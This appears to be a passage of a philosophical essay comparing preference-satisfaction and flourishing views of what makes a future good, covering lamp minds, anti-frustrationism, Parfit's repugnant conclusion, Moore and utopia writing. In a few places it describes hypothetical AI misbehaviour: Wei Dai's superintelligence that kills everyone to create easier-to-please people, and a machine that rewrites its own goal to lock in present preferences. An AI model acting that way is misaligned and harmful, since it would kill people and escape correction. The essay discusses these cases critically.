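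Their argument begins with the fact that a preference shows only that someone thinks one option is better than another. They call it a "thin" concept for this reason. People form their preferences using "thick" concepts such as beauty, humour and health, which both describe and evaluate a thing. Suppose a settler prefers a concert to a quiet evening at home. She may love the music, or she may want company. Her choice doesn't show which, so we can't tell from it whether a recording would satisfy her.

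Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose thinking of a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as beauty and cost, then weighs the standards against each other as far as she can, and finally chooses. The second stage may not produce a ranking. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where he risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If he can't rank these options, like the person who couldn't choose between the pyramids and the panda, no utility function represents his preferences.

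They also argue that we can use expected utility theory to work out how to pursue our preferences consistently, but not to decide which preferences are acceptable. They think that appealing to informed preferences only partly solves this problem. If a person's wants have adapted to oppressive conditions, her new preferences may be no more or less informed than her old ones, so we need another standard to choose between them.

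A preference theorist can accept much of this. Harsanyi never thought that preferences were basic in this sense. In his model, a person who compares two concerts considers what is desirable about each, how desirable it is and whether the concert really has it, and then forms an overall preference. If her preference already takes account of her reasons, we can satisfy it without knowing what they were. We need her reasons to predict what she would want in a new situation or with better information, but we could use her thick concepts to make that prediction and still aim only to satisfy her preferences. So the argument from thick concepts shows that we can't *learn* what people want from their choices alone, but not that anything besides what they want makes a future good.

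The argument about acceptable preferences is more damaging, because it applies however well we understand the sadist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer it with standards suited to each AI system's role, rather than a list of excellent things. Everyone affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. A good assistant, for example, would help a person in light of her values and refuse to harm others for her. It would treat preferences as evidence of what people care about, rather than simply maximising their satisfaction. This seems a sensible way to design an assistant, but the people who negotiate the standards will bring their preferences with them. If the onlookers outnumber the other negotiators, we will have to decide again whether their wish to see a beating should count.

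One reply, *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), agrees that preference data can't guide us where people have no preference, but argues that the data will remain important because there is so much of it. It also points out that the standards for a role can conflict in ways that leave no best option. An assistant that should be both honest and kind may face as hard a choice as the would-be emigrant. This is a fair objection to anyone who hopes standards will remove hard choices, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a good assistant to recognise such choices and leave them to the person concerned.

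More recent papers mostly extend the criticism. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that the usual training methods treat deep moral commitments and superficial tastes alike. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, for example, raters considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but the method reduced their judgements to a single score. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that many of the training datasets consist largely of nonsensical conversations, in which people had to pick the less absurd of two answers. That is a good reason to distrust the data, but preference theorists would distrust it too.

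*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that AI should follow our aspirations and not our flaws. It claims that people's preferences often lead societies towards collapse, even when they are coherent and locally legitimate, so AI shouldn't follow the sum of them. A preference theorist could reply that an aspiration is also a preference, perhaps about what kind of person to be, and that few people want their society to collapse. If the paper means that some aspirations are better than others whatever anyone wants on reflection, it has adopted the flourishing view and needs to specify which ones are better. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we check only whether people got what they said they wanted, we can't tell a system that respects them from one that has changed what they want.

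## What if preferences can be created or rewritten?

Ann has a banana but would prefer an apple. We could satisfy her preference by finding her an apple, or we could make her prefer the banana. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke points out that a theory whose only requirement is to maximise preference satisfaction doesn't settle which we should do. It doesn't even rule out leaving Ann alone and creating somebody else who wants a banana.

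A civilisation that could design minds might find it much easier to create preferences that are easy to satisfy than to satisfy difficult ones. In 2007 a member of Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, asked whether it wouldn't be easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. Wei Dai took up the question in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*. He imagined a superintelligent machine whose goal was to satisfy everyone who ever exists, and thought it might kill everybody alive and replace them with people who were easier to please.

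### Ten people or ten thousand lamp minds

Suppose we have 100 units of resources for making new minds. A full, human-like life takes 10 units. A mind whose only preference is that a certain lamp be lit takes 0.01 units, and the lamp is already on. We can make ten people, 10,000 lamp minds, or nobody.

Suppose each of the ten people would get most of what they want but have five serious wishes that never come true. Of the seven people who already exist, five want us to create the ten people, two want us to leave the resources unused, and none wants lamp minds.

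| | Ten people | 10,000 lamp minds | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied new agents | 10 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Frustrated wishes of new agents | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Existing agents in favour | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Each row is a different interpretation of the preference view. If satisfied agents are what matter, we should make the lamp minds. If only frustration matters, we have no reason to make anybody, and some reason not to make the ten people. If we should do what existing agents want, we should make the ten people, but only because five of the seven happen to want them.

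### Counting satisfied agents

The same resources can support 10 people or 10,000 lamp minds. Even if a lamp mind counts for less than a person because it has only one wish, the lamp minds count for more in total unless each counts for a thousandth of a person or less. If each counts for a hundredth, for example, they total 100 against the people's 10.

Counting satisfied wishes instead of satisfied agents helps only until we give the lamp minds more wishes that are already satisfied. If each of the ten people has 5,000 satisfied wishes and each of the 10,000 lamp minds has one, the people have 50,000 in total and the lamp minds have 10,000. But Tomasik imagines giving everyone the additional preference that 2 + 2 = 4. This preference is already satisfied, so on this way of counting, giving it to everyone would make the world better. If we give each lamp mind ten such wishes from arithmetic,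 the lamp minds have 110,000 satisfied wishes in total, more than the people's 50,000.

This result resembles what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, we can imagine a better, much larger one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. This follows directly if we judge populations by their total welfare, but we can also reach it by steps that look harmless. Suppose there are ten people whose lives each score 100. If we add ten more who score 20, whose lives are worth living and who do no harm to the others, the result seems no worse. If we then share welfare equally so that all twenty score 65, the total rises from 1,200 to 1,300 and the inequality disappears, which seems better. If we keep adding people and sharing welfare, we end up with a vast population whose lives score just above zero. *Reflections on Repugnant Conclusion*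 (2023), a blog post, describes three options, each of which many people have chosen. We can reject a premise that looks sensible, find a flaw in the reasoning, or accept the odd conclusion.

Each lamp mind has everything it wants, whereas the people in Parfit's population have lives that are only just good enough. So if making lamp minds seems a terrible use of resources, the reason can't be that they are badly off by their own standards. The reason may be that wanting a lamp to be lit isn't much of a life. Parfit hoped to avoid the repugnant conclusion in a similar way, by giving special weight to the best things in life. But a supporter of the preference view can't call a lamp mind's life poor on these grounds without judging wants by their content.

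A critical-level view avoids the repugnant conclusion without such judgements. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe it as counting only welfare above some positive level and subtracting any shortfall below it. Suppose we apply this to preference satisfaction, score each person at 1 and each lamp mind at 0.01, and set the critical level at 0.1. The ten people are then worth 10 × 0.9 = 9, and the lamp minds are worth 10,000 × (0.01 − 0.1) = −900. This makes it very bad to create 10,000 minds that have all they want, and worse than creating a hundred people whose lives score −1, which comes to 100 × (−1 − 0.1) = −110. It is also hard to see how a preference theorist could justify the critical level, since none of the minds wants there to be one.

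### Counting only frustration

The lamp minds lose their advantage if satisfying a new preference adds no value. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is as good as not having the preference. He calls this anti-frustrationism. Tomasik quotes his slogan that we have "obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers".

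One of Parfit's examples supports Fehige's view. Somebody offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have an ample supply. If satisfying a strong desire is good in itself, the offer would do you a lot of good, but most people would turn it down.

Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, a chapter from the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, reached a similar view in reply to H. L. A. Hart, who had asked why newly created preferences can't outweigh a person's desire to live if other people's preferences can. If new preferences can outweigh it, it might be acceptable to kill a settler painlessly and replace her with another who is just as keen to live. Singer answered that we have a reason to give thirsty people water, but no reason to make people thirsty so that we can give them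 water. He allowed that people walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite, but they do this because they already want the pleasure of eating hungrily, not because it is good to have one more desire to satisfy.

Singer suggested thinking of each new unsatisfied preference as a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the preference cancels the debit but leaves no credit. This explains why most people think it wrong to have a child who will be miserable for a year or two and then die, but don't think anyone is obliged to have a happy child. In another of Parfit's cases, a woman who conceives now will have a child with a defect that makes its life worse but still worth living. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without the defect. If she doesn't wait, her child can't complain, since it would otherwise never have existed, yet she seems to have done something wrong. The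 debit model explains this too, because the child she created has more uncancelled debits than the other child would have had.

In a comment on Singer's chapter, Leslie Francis objected that for a utilitarian, a larger gain can still outweigh a debit. The debit model rules out gains from new people, which gives Singer an answer to Hart's question about replacements. But a gain to people who already exist could still outweigh the debit, so Singer hasn't shown that we may never sacrifice the settler.

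Singer himself saw that the model has a much worse consequence. Everyone has some desires that are never satisfied, so the model implies that even the best life leaves a small debit and that it would have been better if none of us had been born. He compared two universes. In the Peopled Universe, several billion self-aware beings enjoy love, friendship, meaningful work, and music as good as Mozart's, but they are mortal and can't satisfy all their desires. In the Nonsentient Universe, no sentient life ever exists. If frustration is all that counts, the Nonsentient Universe is better, and it would be better even if the Peopled Universe contained only a single frustrated wish. In our example, someone who adopts the model to avoid making lamp minds must still prefer them to the ten people, because the lamp minds have no frustrated wishes.

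Anti-frustrationists don't have to oppose every birth. A couple who long for a child will be frustrated without one, which counts in favour of having one. Their view also doesn't allow killing people just because they will have frustrated wishes, since most of them want to live. But existing people's wishes might not be enough to rule out ending humanity. Suppose that a painless end to the world would frustrate 1,000 wishes for each of 8 billion living people, and that everyone born later would have ten frustrated wishes. Ending the world would then prevent more frustration than it caused if more than 800 billion people would otherwise be born.

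Singer thought it obvious that the Peopled Universe was better, and concluded that there must be some value that doesn't depend on preferences. This value might consist of pleasure alone, or include love, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty. He admitted that he had no argument to persuade someone who disagreed. A preference utilitarian could call the two universes equally good and attribute our reluctance to agree to an evolved instinct to reproduce. On the debit model, though, she would have to say that the Peopled Universe was worse. Another commentator on the chapter replied that no value is independent of preferences, and that people who prefer an empty universe just have weird preferences.

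McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that we should reject the debit model itself. He uses Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires. A desire for water is usually conditional, because satisfying it matters only if you are going to stay alive. A categorical desire gives you a reason to stay alive, as a botanist's desire to finish her study of orchids might. We are born with no desires at all and acquire categorical ones later. McMahan says that if acquiring and satisfying them did us no positive good, then on a preference-based account of welfare nobody could be well off. At best, people could avoid being badly off. He also quotes Bertrand Russell, who thought that being without some of the things you want is "an indispensable part of happiness".

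An anti-frustrationist could accept all this and say that no life has a value above zero. That would be an odd conclusion for someone drawn to the preference view because she thought it good for people to get what they want.

McMahan argues that Singer's appeal to a second kind of value doesn't solve the problem either. If the love and knowledge in a new life can outweigh its frustrated desires, we may create people. But then the love and knowledge in several new lives could outweigh one existing person's desire to go on living, which would make that person replaceable again. If this second kind of value can never outweigh frustrated desires, nobody is replaceable, but having children is wrong. Singer could avoid this by saying that people have a right not to be killed, whatever the balance of value. But Hart's challenge was to use only people's preferences, not rights, to explain why replacing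 them is wrong.

### Counting what existing agents want

Tomasik suggests that we could understand the preference view as valuing whatever existing agents want, rather than the event of a preference being satisfied. Giving everyone the preference that 2 + 2 = 4 would then be pointless, since nobody asked for it, and we would have no reason to make lamp minds for people who don't want any.

This also makes the value of the ten people depend entirely on who else is around, even though the lives we could create stay the same. If four of the five who want them die before we decide, the two who want nothing done are in the majority, and it becomes best to create nobody. If a hundred lamp enthusiasts arrive, it becomes best to create lamp minds.

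Singer's example of climate policy shows why this matters. Under Business As Usual, we go on burning cheap fuel, and we and our grandchildren live a little better. Under Sustainability, we make do with less, and people live much better for many centuries afterwards. The choice also affects who meets whom and therefore who is born. People living in the twenty-third century under Business As Usual can't complain about it, because they wouldn't have existed without it and we are assuming that their lives are worth living. If we consider only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, and they are selfish, we should choose Business As Usual, but Singer thinks this leaves out something vital.

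One of Wei Dai's readers pointed out that many living people do care about later generations, and called those generations lucky. They are lucky, because if we all stopped caring about them, this version of the preference view would give us no reason to start again.

Tomasik tries to account for future agents by judging each choice by the wishes of whoever would exist if we made it. In his example, one option creates a being that wishes it had never been created and another creates one that doesn't mind, so we should prefer the second. The rule works there, but in other cases it can justify whichever choice we make. Suppose we could create 10,000 minds that would desperately want to exist, but the seven people already alive don't want them. If we create the minds, their wishes outweigh those of the seven, so creating them was right. If we don't, only the seven people's wishes count, so not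 creating them was right too.

Wei Dai found a related problem with building a machine to satisfy the preferences of whoever is alive at the time. Suppose six of the ten people alive today want a city and four want a forest, but in fifty years seven out of ten will want the forest. The machine starts building the city, but it foresees that in fifty years it will pull the city down, which today's majority would hate. So it has a reason to rewrite its goal now so that it serves today's people forever. Wei Dai doubted that any utilitarian would want the people alive at one arbitrary moment to shape the whole future.

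A reader objected that only a badly programmed machine would do this, since serving whoever is alive isn't the same goal as serving the people of today. We could give the machine the fixed goal of satisfying whoever is alive at any given moment. That would remove its reason to rewrite itself, but would give it a reason to ensure that later people are easy to please, which was the original problem.

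### Counting everyone who could exist

Counting all possible agents, whether or not anyone creates them, might seem fairer. Wei Dai, who mentions that the economist Robin Hanson favours something like this, asks how much weight each possible agent should get.

Joe Carlsmith noticed that the idea has strange results even with one possible agent. Suppose we could use some steel either to make paperclips or to build a paperclipper, which would want paperclips but wouldn't care about existing. If we can make more paperclips from the steel than it would ever make, we satisfy its preferences best by never creating it, even though building it may seem like the kind thing to do for it.

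There are also infinitely many possible agents, with every possible utility function. For any agent that scores the civilisation at 1, the wilderness at 0.5 and paperclips at 0, there is another that scores them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Their scores for each outcome add up to 1. Another of Wei Dai's readers concluded that if we weighted all possible utility functions equally, they would cancel out and leave us with no ranking.

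Carlsmith wasn't sure whether they would cancel out or produce something crazier, but he found the project hopeless and unappealing either way. If we counted a random sample of possible agents instead, we would be randomising the universe, as in his case of a machine that keeps producing agents with random goals. To get a sensible answer, we would have to give some possible agents more weight than others. We could favour those whose goals we admire, but then we'd be judging preferences by their content. Or we could favour those that existing people want to create, but then the answer would again depend on existing people's wishes.

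### Changing people who already exist

It sometimes seems right to change what a person wants. In one of Zinke's examples, a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't fix. Her parents might encourage an interest in painting or sport instead. In another, a couple can afford only one honeymoon and are determined to go together, but she wants the mountains and he wants the sea. If a friend persuades one of them to prefer the other's choice, both can have what they want.

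But if we may change people's preferences whenever this increases satisfaction, we should go much further. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. For example, if the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, she will passionately want it to have died on a Tuesday. Plugging everyone in would make preference satisfaction as high as it could be for the people who exist, so if preference satisfaction is all that matters, we ought to do it.

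Most people would object, and many have a strong preference that nobody tamper with their preferences. Zinke answers that the machine can avoid violating this preference by deleting it first. That works only if a preference stops counting when its owner loses it. If a settler's wish to keep her preferences unaltered counts because she has it now, deleting that wish violates it.

Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy people's actual preferences and change them only when we can't satisfy them. The rule gives sensible answers, but Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it, because the reasons for it seem to involve autonomy, and only satisfaction has value under preference utilitarianism.

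This is a good objection to counting satisfied preferences wherever they come from, but it has less force if we count what existing people want. The machine gives the settler nothing that she wants now, so we have no reason to plug her in. The teenager probably wants a life in which some of her ambitions succeed, and if she understood how bad her voice was, she might be glad to lose her ambition to sing. Her parents can then encourage her to paint because it would help her get something she already wants. If she knew the truth and still preferred to keep the dream and fail, they couldn't justify encouraging her to paint by appealing to her wishes.

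People can also change their own preferences through the choices they make. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist considers a man who would prefer to be single if he married, and to be married if he stayed single. Bykvist thinks the man should compare how he would feel about each life while living it, and ignore how he would feel about the life he didn't lead. Suppose that as a husband he would rate marriage at 6 and single life at 8, and that as a bachelor he would rate single life at 5 and marriage at 9. On this view he should compare the 6 with the 5 and marry, even though he will then wish he hadn't. This comparison alone gives no reason to refuse the adjustment machine, since anyone plugged into it would rate that life as highly as possible.

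Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) counts a person's present values as well, proposing that she take a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Suppose a conservationist would always rate life in the forest at 6. She now rates city life at 2, but would come to rate it at 9 if she moved there. If her present and future selves count equally, the city scores 5.5 and she should stay. If her future self gets 60 per cent of the weight, the city scores 6.2 and she should go. The same averaging can give her reason to stay out of the adjustment machine, but only if she doesn't give too much weight to the values she would have inside it.

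The selves' preferences don't determine those weights, just as two people's utility functions don't determine how to compare them. Tomasik remarks that in ordinary life the present self has all the power. Someone who firmly resolved last month to exercise three times a week may stop caring, and the self who made the resolution can do nothing about it. Some of these conflicts are less serious than they look. A boy who wants to be a palaeontologist and later chooses another career hasn't necessarily betrayed his younger self. Tomasik thinks the boy mostly wanted to do what would make him happy, and was wrong about what that would be.

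### Contentment by design

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that future people could engineer their own preferences, and those of their offspring, to be highly satisfied by "tragically mediocre circumstances". Since everyone would be content, perhaps nobody would notice that anything had gone wrong.

Suppose the settlers in the distant region find that concerts and universities are expensive, so they design children who want only a warm room and enough to eat. They haven't overridden anyone's wishes, because the children never wanted anything else. Telling the children about other ways to live doesn't solve the problem. The women Martha Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh wanted better conditions once they learned what was possible, but these children could sit through a concert, understand it perfectly and still prefer the warm room.

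The design succeeds if we count satisfied agents, or if we count only frustrated preferences. If we count what existing people want, the parents may object, since they might want their descendants to have music. But if the parents would also be content with warm rooms, no one would object.

A preference theorist can reply that Moorhouse and MacAskill have assumed a standard by which the circumstances are mediocre, and that all parents shape what their children want. If we are born without desires, as McMahan says, a child who grows up loving music also got that love partly from other people, and there is no original set of wishes that the designers failed to respect. This reply is strong, but it leaves her with no objection to the warm rooms except that some people alive today dislike the idea.

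The version of the preference view that handles these cases best counts only the wishes of people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. It gives no credit for creating new wishes and satisfying them, and it allows us to change people's wishes only in ways they already have reason to welcome. Its supporters can reject the lamp minds, the addictive drug and the adjustment machine without ranking anyone's wants by their worth. They have more trouble with the child who would be miserable for a year or two and then die, because the child isn't among the people who count before we create it. They could add that frustrating new people's wishes is bad, but if satisfying those wishes isn't also good, the empty universe is again better than the populated one.

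There are also fewer preferences for this version to count the further ahead we look. Large choices change who is born, so after a few centuries there may be hardly anyone who would have existed whatever we did, which leaves the wishes of people alive now. Anyone who thinks the Peopled Universe would be better than an empty one, even if nobody alive today cared which came about, has to appeal to something other than preferences, as Singer did.

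## Why might some futures be better even if nobody prefers them?

Singer's two universes led him to a value that doesn't depend on preferences, and he thought it might include the appreciation of beauty. G. E. Moore had gone further and argued that beauty has value even where nobody could ever appreciate it.

In Chapter III of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued against Henry Sidgwick's view that nothing is good apart from its relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling. Sidgwick said that people call scenery beautiful, but that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could contemplate. Moore replied that he did think it rational. He asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever lived in or ever will. One has the most beautiful mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other is one heap of filth. Moore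 thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing better.

Moore admitted that in any real choice something else will matter more than unseen beauty, and that the beautiful world would be even better if people were there to enjoy it. But if the unseen world has even a little value of its own, Sidgwick's principle is false.

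This experiment is hard to run fairly because we have to picture the worlds to compare them, and we react to the filth as if we were standing next to it. A preference theorist can also point out that Moore himself prefers the beautiful world, and can count his preference like the conservationist's wish for a forest he will never visit. To separate the two views, we have to remove this preference. Suppose the last person alive must decide which world will exist after her death, and she doesn't care which. On the preference view, she has no reason to choose either. Moore would say she should still choose the beautiful one. People who agreed with him at first may find this harder to accept. If so, their first reaction probably came partly from their own liking for beautiful scenery.

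Someone can agree with Sidgwick about unseen beauty and still hold the flourishing view. Sidgwick allowed that the only thing besides happiness that could be good as an ultimate end is the perfection or excellence of human existence. Most of what the settlers hope for is of this kind, since things like friendship exist only in people's lives. They only have to claim that friendship would be good even for people who had never thought of wanting it.

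### Wholes and their parts

Moore gave unseen beauty little value, but he ranked the enjoyment of beautiful things among the greatest goods. These views are consistent because he thought a whole could be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. For example, an unseen waterfall might be worth 1, and a feeling of delight, considered apart from its object, might also be worth 1. A person watching the waterfall with delight might be worth 50, and the extra 48 comes from combining them. Moore thought the feeling had to suit its object. Someone who sees that the waterfall is beautiful but feels no delight misses most of the good, and someone who feels the same delight at something ugly may be in a bad state.

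If he is right, two futures could contain the same amounts of affection and delight but differ greatly in value because people in one love friends who love them back, while people in the other feel that affection for puppets.

The principle is easy to abuse. Whenever the values of the parts add up to a total we dislike, we can say that the whole has extra value and choose an amount that gives the answer we wanted. To use the principle honestly, we need to say in advance which combinations are valuable, and why.

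### Perfectionism and the best things in life

Moore presented his book as a clean break with earlier ethics, but Thomas Hurka notes in *Moore in the Middle* (2003) that early reviewers found its criticisms "not altogether original". Hurka's own theory, in *Perfectionism* (1993), revives Aristotle's idea that the best life develops human nature. By human nature he means the properties that are essential to human beings and that they have because they are living things. The second condition excludes trivial properties such as taking up space. He arrives at three kinds of excellence: physical excellence, knowledge, and success in carrying out one's aims.

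Hurka ranks knowledge and aims by their structure. A belief is worth more if it explains many others. The law of gravitation explains the tides, the orbits of the planets and the fall of an apple, while the number of blades of grass on a lawn explains almost nothing. Similarly, an aim is worth more if it organises many smaller aims over a long time. A perfectionist can therefore say what is missing from the life of Rawls's man who counts blades of grass without claiming that grass is an unworthy subject, and her answer doesn't depend on whether he wants to understand anything.

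In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit used a different kind of perfectionism to resist the repugnant conclusion. On this view, losing one of the best things in life is a change for the worse, even if the change brings a great net benefit to the people it affects. He imagined moving step by step from world A, where a few people have wonderful lives, to world Z, where a vast number have lives barely worth living. In the first step we lose Mozart's music, in the second Haydn's, and in the third Venice. The people in Z never suffer, but they have only muzak and potatoes.

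Parfit also imagined choosing for himself between a century of ecstasy and an endless life with nothing good except muzak and potatoes. Each day of the endless life would be slightly worth living, so the total value of its days would eventually exceed that of the century. Parfit thought the century would still be better for him.

We can explain how no quantity of a lesser good could make up for the loss of a greater one by letting the lesser good count for less as we add more of it. Suppose Mozart's music is worth 10, the first drab life is worth 1, the second a half, the third a quarter, and so on. However many drab lives we add, their total never exceeds 2, so they can't make up for losing Mozart. This works better than treating Mozart's music as infinitely more valuable than muzak. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving it would then be worth more than any number of drab lives for certain,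 which breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. If the music is worth 10, a one-in-ten chance of saving it is worth only 1, which is less than three drab lives. But the twenty-first drab life adds less than a millionth, although it is just as good for the person who lives it as the first was for somebody else.

Neither method deals with Parfit's small steps. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, so we might accept the loss of Mozart if many more people could enjoy Haydn. If enough of the next best thing can always make up for a loss, a series of these trades leaves us with only muzak. To avoid this, the perfectionist has to say that at some step no amount of the next best thing is enough, but whichever step she picks, the two things being traded will seem too similar to justify stopping there.

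*The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that we dislike world Z because we fail to imagine it properly, and may picture something like a medieval peasant's life. This is a good warning, but world Z would still lack Venice even if we pictured it correctly. *Reflections on Repugnant Conclusion* objects that we know how to make babies but not how to create "drab universes of mediocrities". A civilisation that could make 10,000 lamp minds would know how to create such a universe.

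A more serious problem is that a life can be barely worth living for different reasons. Suppose everyone in a vast population hears Mozart each evening and spends the day in so much pain that the two almost cancel out. These people haven't lost any of the best things in life, so Parfit's perfectionism gives us no reason to think world A is better than theirs.

### What would people do in utopia?

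*Principia Ethica* says little about what people with far greater powers might do with their time. *Fun Theory*, a series of essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, takes up this question. Critics such as George Orwell had complained that authors can't imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. Yudkowsky thinks many imagined paradises fail because they remove effort along with hardship. In his view, people need challenges, a steady supply of new things to learn, and the experience of getting better at something by their own strength.

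One of Yudkowsky's examples comes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. A character who lives as a computer program has set up his mind so that he finds carving table legs deeply satisfying, and he has made more than 160,000 of them. On the preference view, it's hard to see what has gone wrong, because he wants to carve table legs and chose to want this. Yudkowsky thinks a good life needs novelty that teaches a person something, and carving another table leg won't teach the character anything.

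In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future could lose nearly all its worth if it lacked just one thing people care about, which would make a good future easy to miss. He describes three minds, each with almost all of our values. The first lacks only our dislike of repetition, so it replays one superb experience forever. The second has the feelings of making discoveries and finding the perfect lover, but discovers nothing and loves nobody. The third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure the third mind is possible, but he writes that a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be". On this point he agrees with Sidgwick rather than Moore.

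All three minds get exactly what they want. Yudkowsky thinks that our kind of boredom is an accident of evolution rather than a law of the universe, and that any standard by which we call a change an improvement exists only in human brains. So when he calls the repetitive future worthless, he is judging it by values that people have now, even if nobody in that future shares them. The settler who would regret her descendants' indifference to music can likewise judge their future by her own values. These judgments don't require objective values, but the paperclipper can judge a future without paperclips worthless in the same way. To say that the paperclipper is *mistaken*, we would need a claim as strong as Moore's.

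In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) writes as a possible future person who hopes we will bring him into existence. He asks us to protect our lives from ageing and disease, expand our minds, and raise our well-being far above what our brains now allow. His appeal for larger minds includes a good argument that there may be goods we fail to want only because we lack the faculties to perceive them. If human beings had no ear for music, for example, they wouldn't miss it.

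A preference theorist can say that we would want these goods if we were better informed. Bostrom's letter-writer encourages this reply by promising that anyone who visited utopia for a day would call it home. But a visitor to the happiness machines might also want to stay. If we think staying would be a mistake there but not in utopia, a visitor's wish to stay can't be what makes utopia good.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose requires human effort. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts this with most earlier utopias, where people still have problems but handle them better. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, writes that Bostrom regards the loss of paid work as a fairly superficial problem, because people could learn to live well at leisure. The deeper problem is that leisure would lose much of its point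 too. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition our bodies while we slept, or to study if a machine could edit new skills into our brains.

Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. People could have intense pleasure and experiences of great beauty, and take on artificial purposes, which are tasks done for their own sake. The Independent gives his example of climbing Mount Everest, which nobody needs to do even now. It also mentions making a gift by hand for someone you care about, which a machine couldn't do for you, though it could make a finer gift.

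The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in utopia would spend their time playing games. He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, wants the ball in the hole but refuses to carry it there. Hurka later argued that games are valuable because a difficult achievement can be good even when its goal is trivial. So a perfectionist has more reason to be hopeful about life after work than someone who thinks effort matters only for its results.

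Hammerton notes that games might not be enough for a meaningful life on Thaddeus Metz's theory, which requires such a life to produce something of value. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating the good around us could be enough. Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so we can't tell whether more of one makes up for less of the other. Supporters of the flourishing view therefore need a rule for comparing bliss with achievement, a problem similar to the one preference theorists have with scales.

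Transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings through technology, often describe utopia as a place where people are happier, cleverer and longer-lived. Yet most people would put their friends and families first if you asked them what makes their lives meaningful. The main benefit of longer lives might be that friends could spend centuries together, and a society might gain more from learning to prevent loneliness than from only making everybody cleverer.

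### New wants and identical lives

The simplest preference view, which adds up satisfied preferences, gives different answers from the flourishing view when we change what people want or how alike they are.

| Change to the future | Adding up satisfied preferences | Flourishing view |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains a new want and satisfies it | Better | Better only if getting or enjoying the thing is worthwhile |
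| An excellent thing appears that nobody wants | No better | May be better |
| People's lives become more varied | Better only if somebody wants variety | May be better in itself |
| A million copies live one excellent life | A million times as good as one life | Somewhere between one and a million times as good |

Supporters of the flourishing view disagree about the last case. Suppose an excellent life is worth 100, with 60 coming from the person's friendships and pleasures and 40 from a theorem that she is the first to prove. If a million copies of her live in sealed worlds and prove the same theorem, they have a million sets of friendships, but we might say that together they have added only one theorem to what minds understand. Their lives would then be worth 60 million plus 40, while the lives of a million people who each proved a different theorem would be worth 100 million.

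Many people would agree that the varied future is better. But on this way of counting, another copy of the excellent life adds 60, while a new and different life worth only 70 adds 70. This implies that we should create the different person, even though her life would go worse than the copy's. The copy could also ask why her work should count for less because somebody she will never meet has done the same thing. We can answer that her life is just as good *for her* but adds less to the value of the future as a whole. Someone who thinks the value of a future is just the value of the lives in it will reject this answer.

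### Can something be good for a person it leaves cold?

Peter Railton, who described the thirsty traveller Lonnie, also wrote the sentence critics of objective lists quote most often. He called a theory "intolerably alienated" if it allowed a person's good to hold no attraction for that person. Philosophers call the requirement that a person's good must hold some attraction for them the resonance constraint.

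Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, gives the example of Ann, whose job is tedious, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to insist that these are good for her because work, family and religion are good for most people. The constraint concerns what is good *for* someone, so it doesn't affect Moore's claim about a world with nobody in it. But it does apply to the settlers' choice, because they want a civilisation that is good for the people who live there.

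Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, finds several ideas behind the constraint. The first is that a good must fit the person, which he thinks is too vague to settle much. Another is that the person has authority over what is good for her, but supporters of objective lists deny this. A third is that nobody can be alienated from her own good, and Alwood argues that no theory of welfare can accept this. He imagines John, who believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. John gets many ordinary things he wants and insists that they don't benefit him. A desire theorist has to say that John is wrong, and therefore that he is alienated from his own good.

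The remaining idea is that a thing can't be good for someone if it leaves her emotionally cold. Hedonists can accept this, and Fanciullo defends a version that supporters of objective lists can accept too: a thing is good for a person only if having it involves some positive feeling connected with it. She doesn't have to value the thing itself. A woman who thinks friendship is worthless may still have had years of joy and affection with her friends, and it isn't absurd to say the friendships were good for her. This version also allows things to be good for babies and cats, which have feelings but probably don't value anything.

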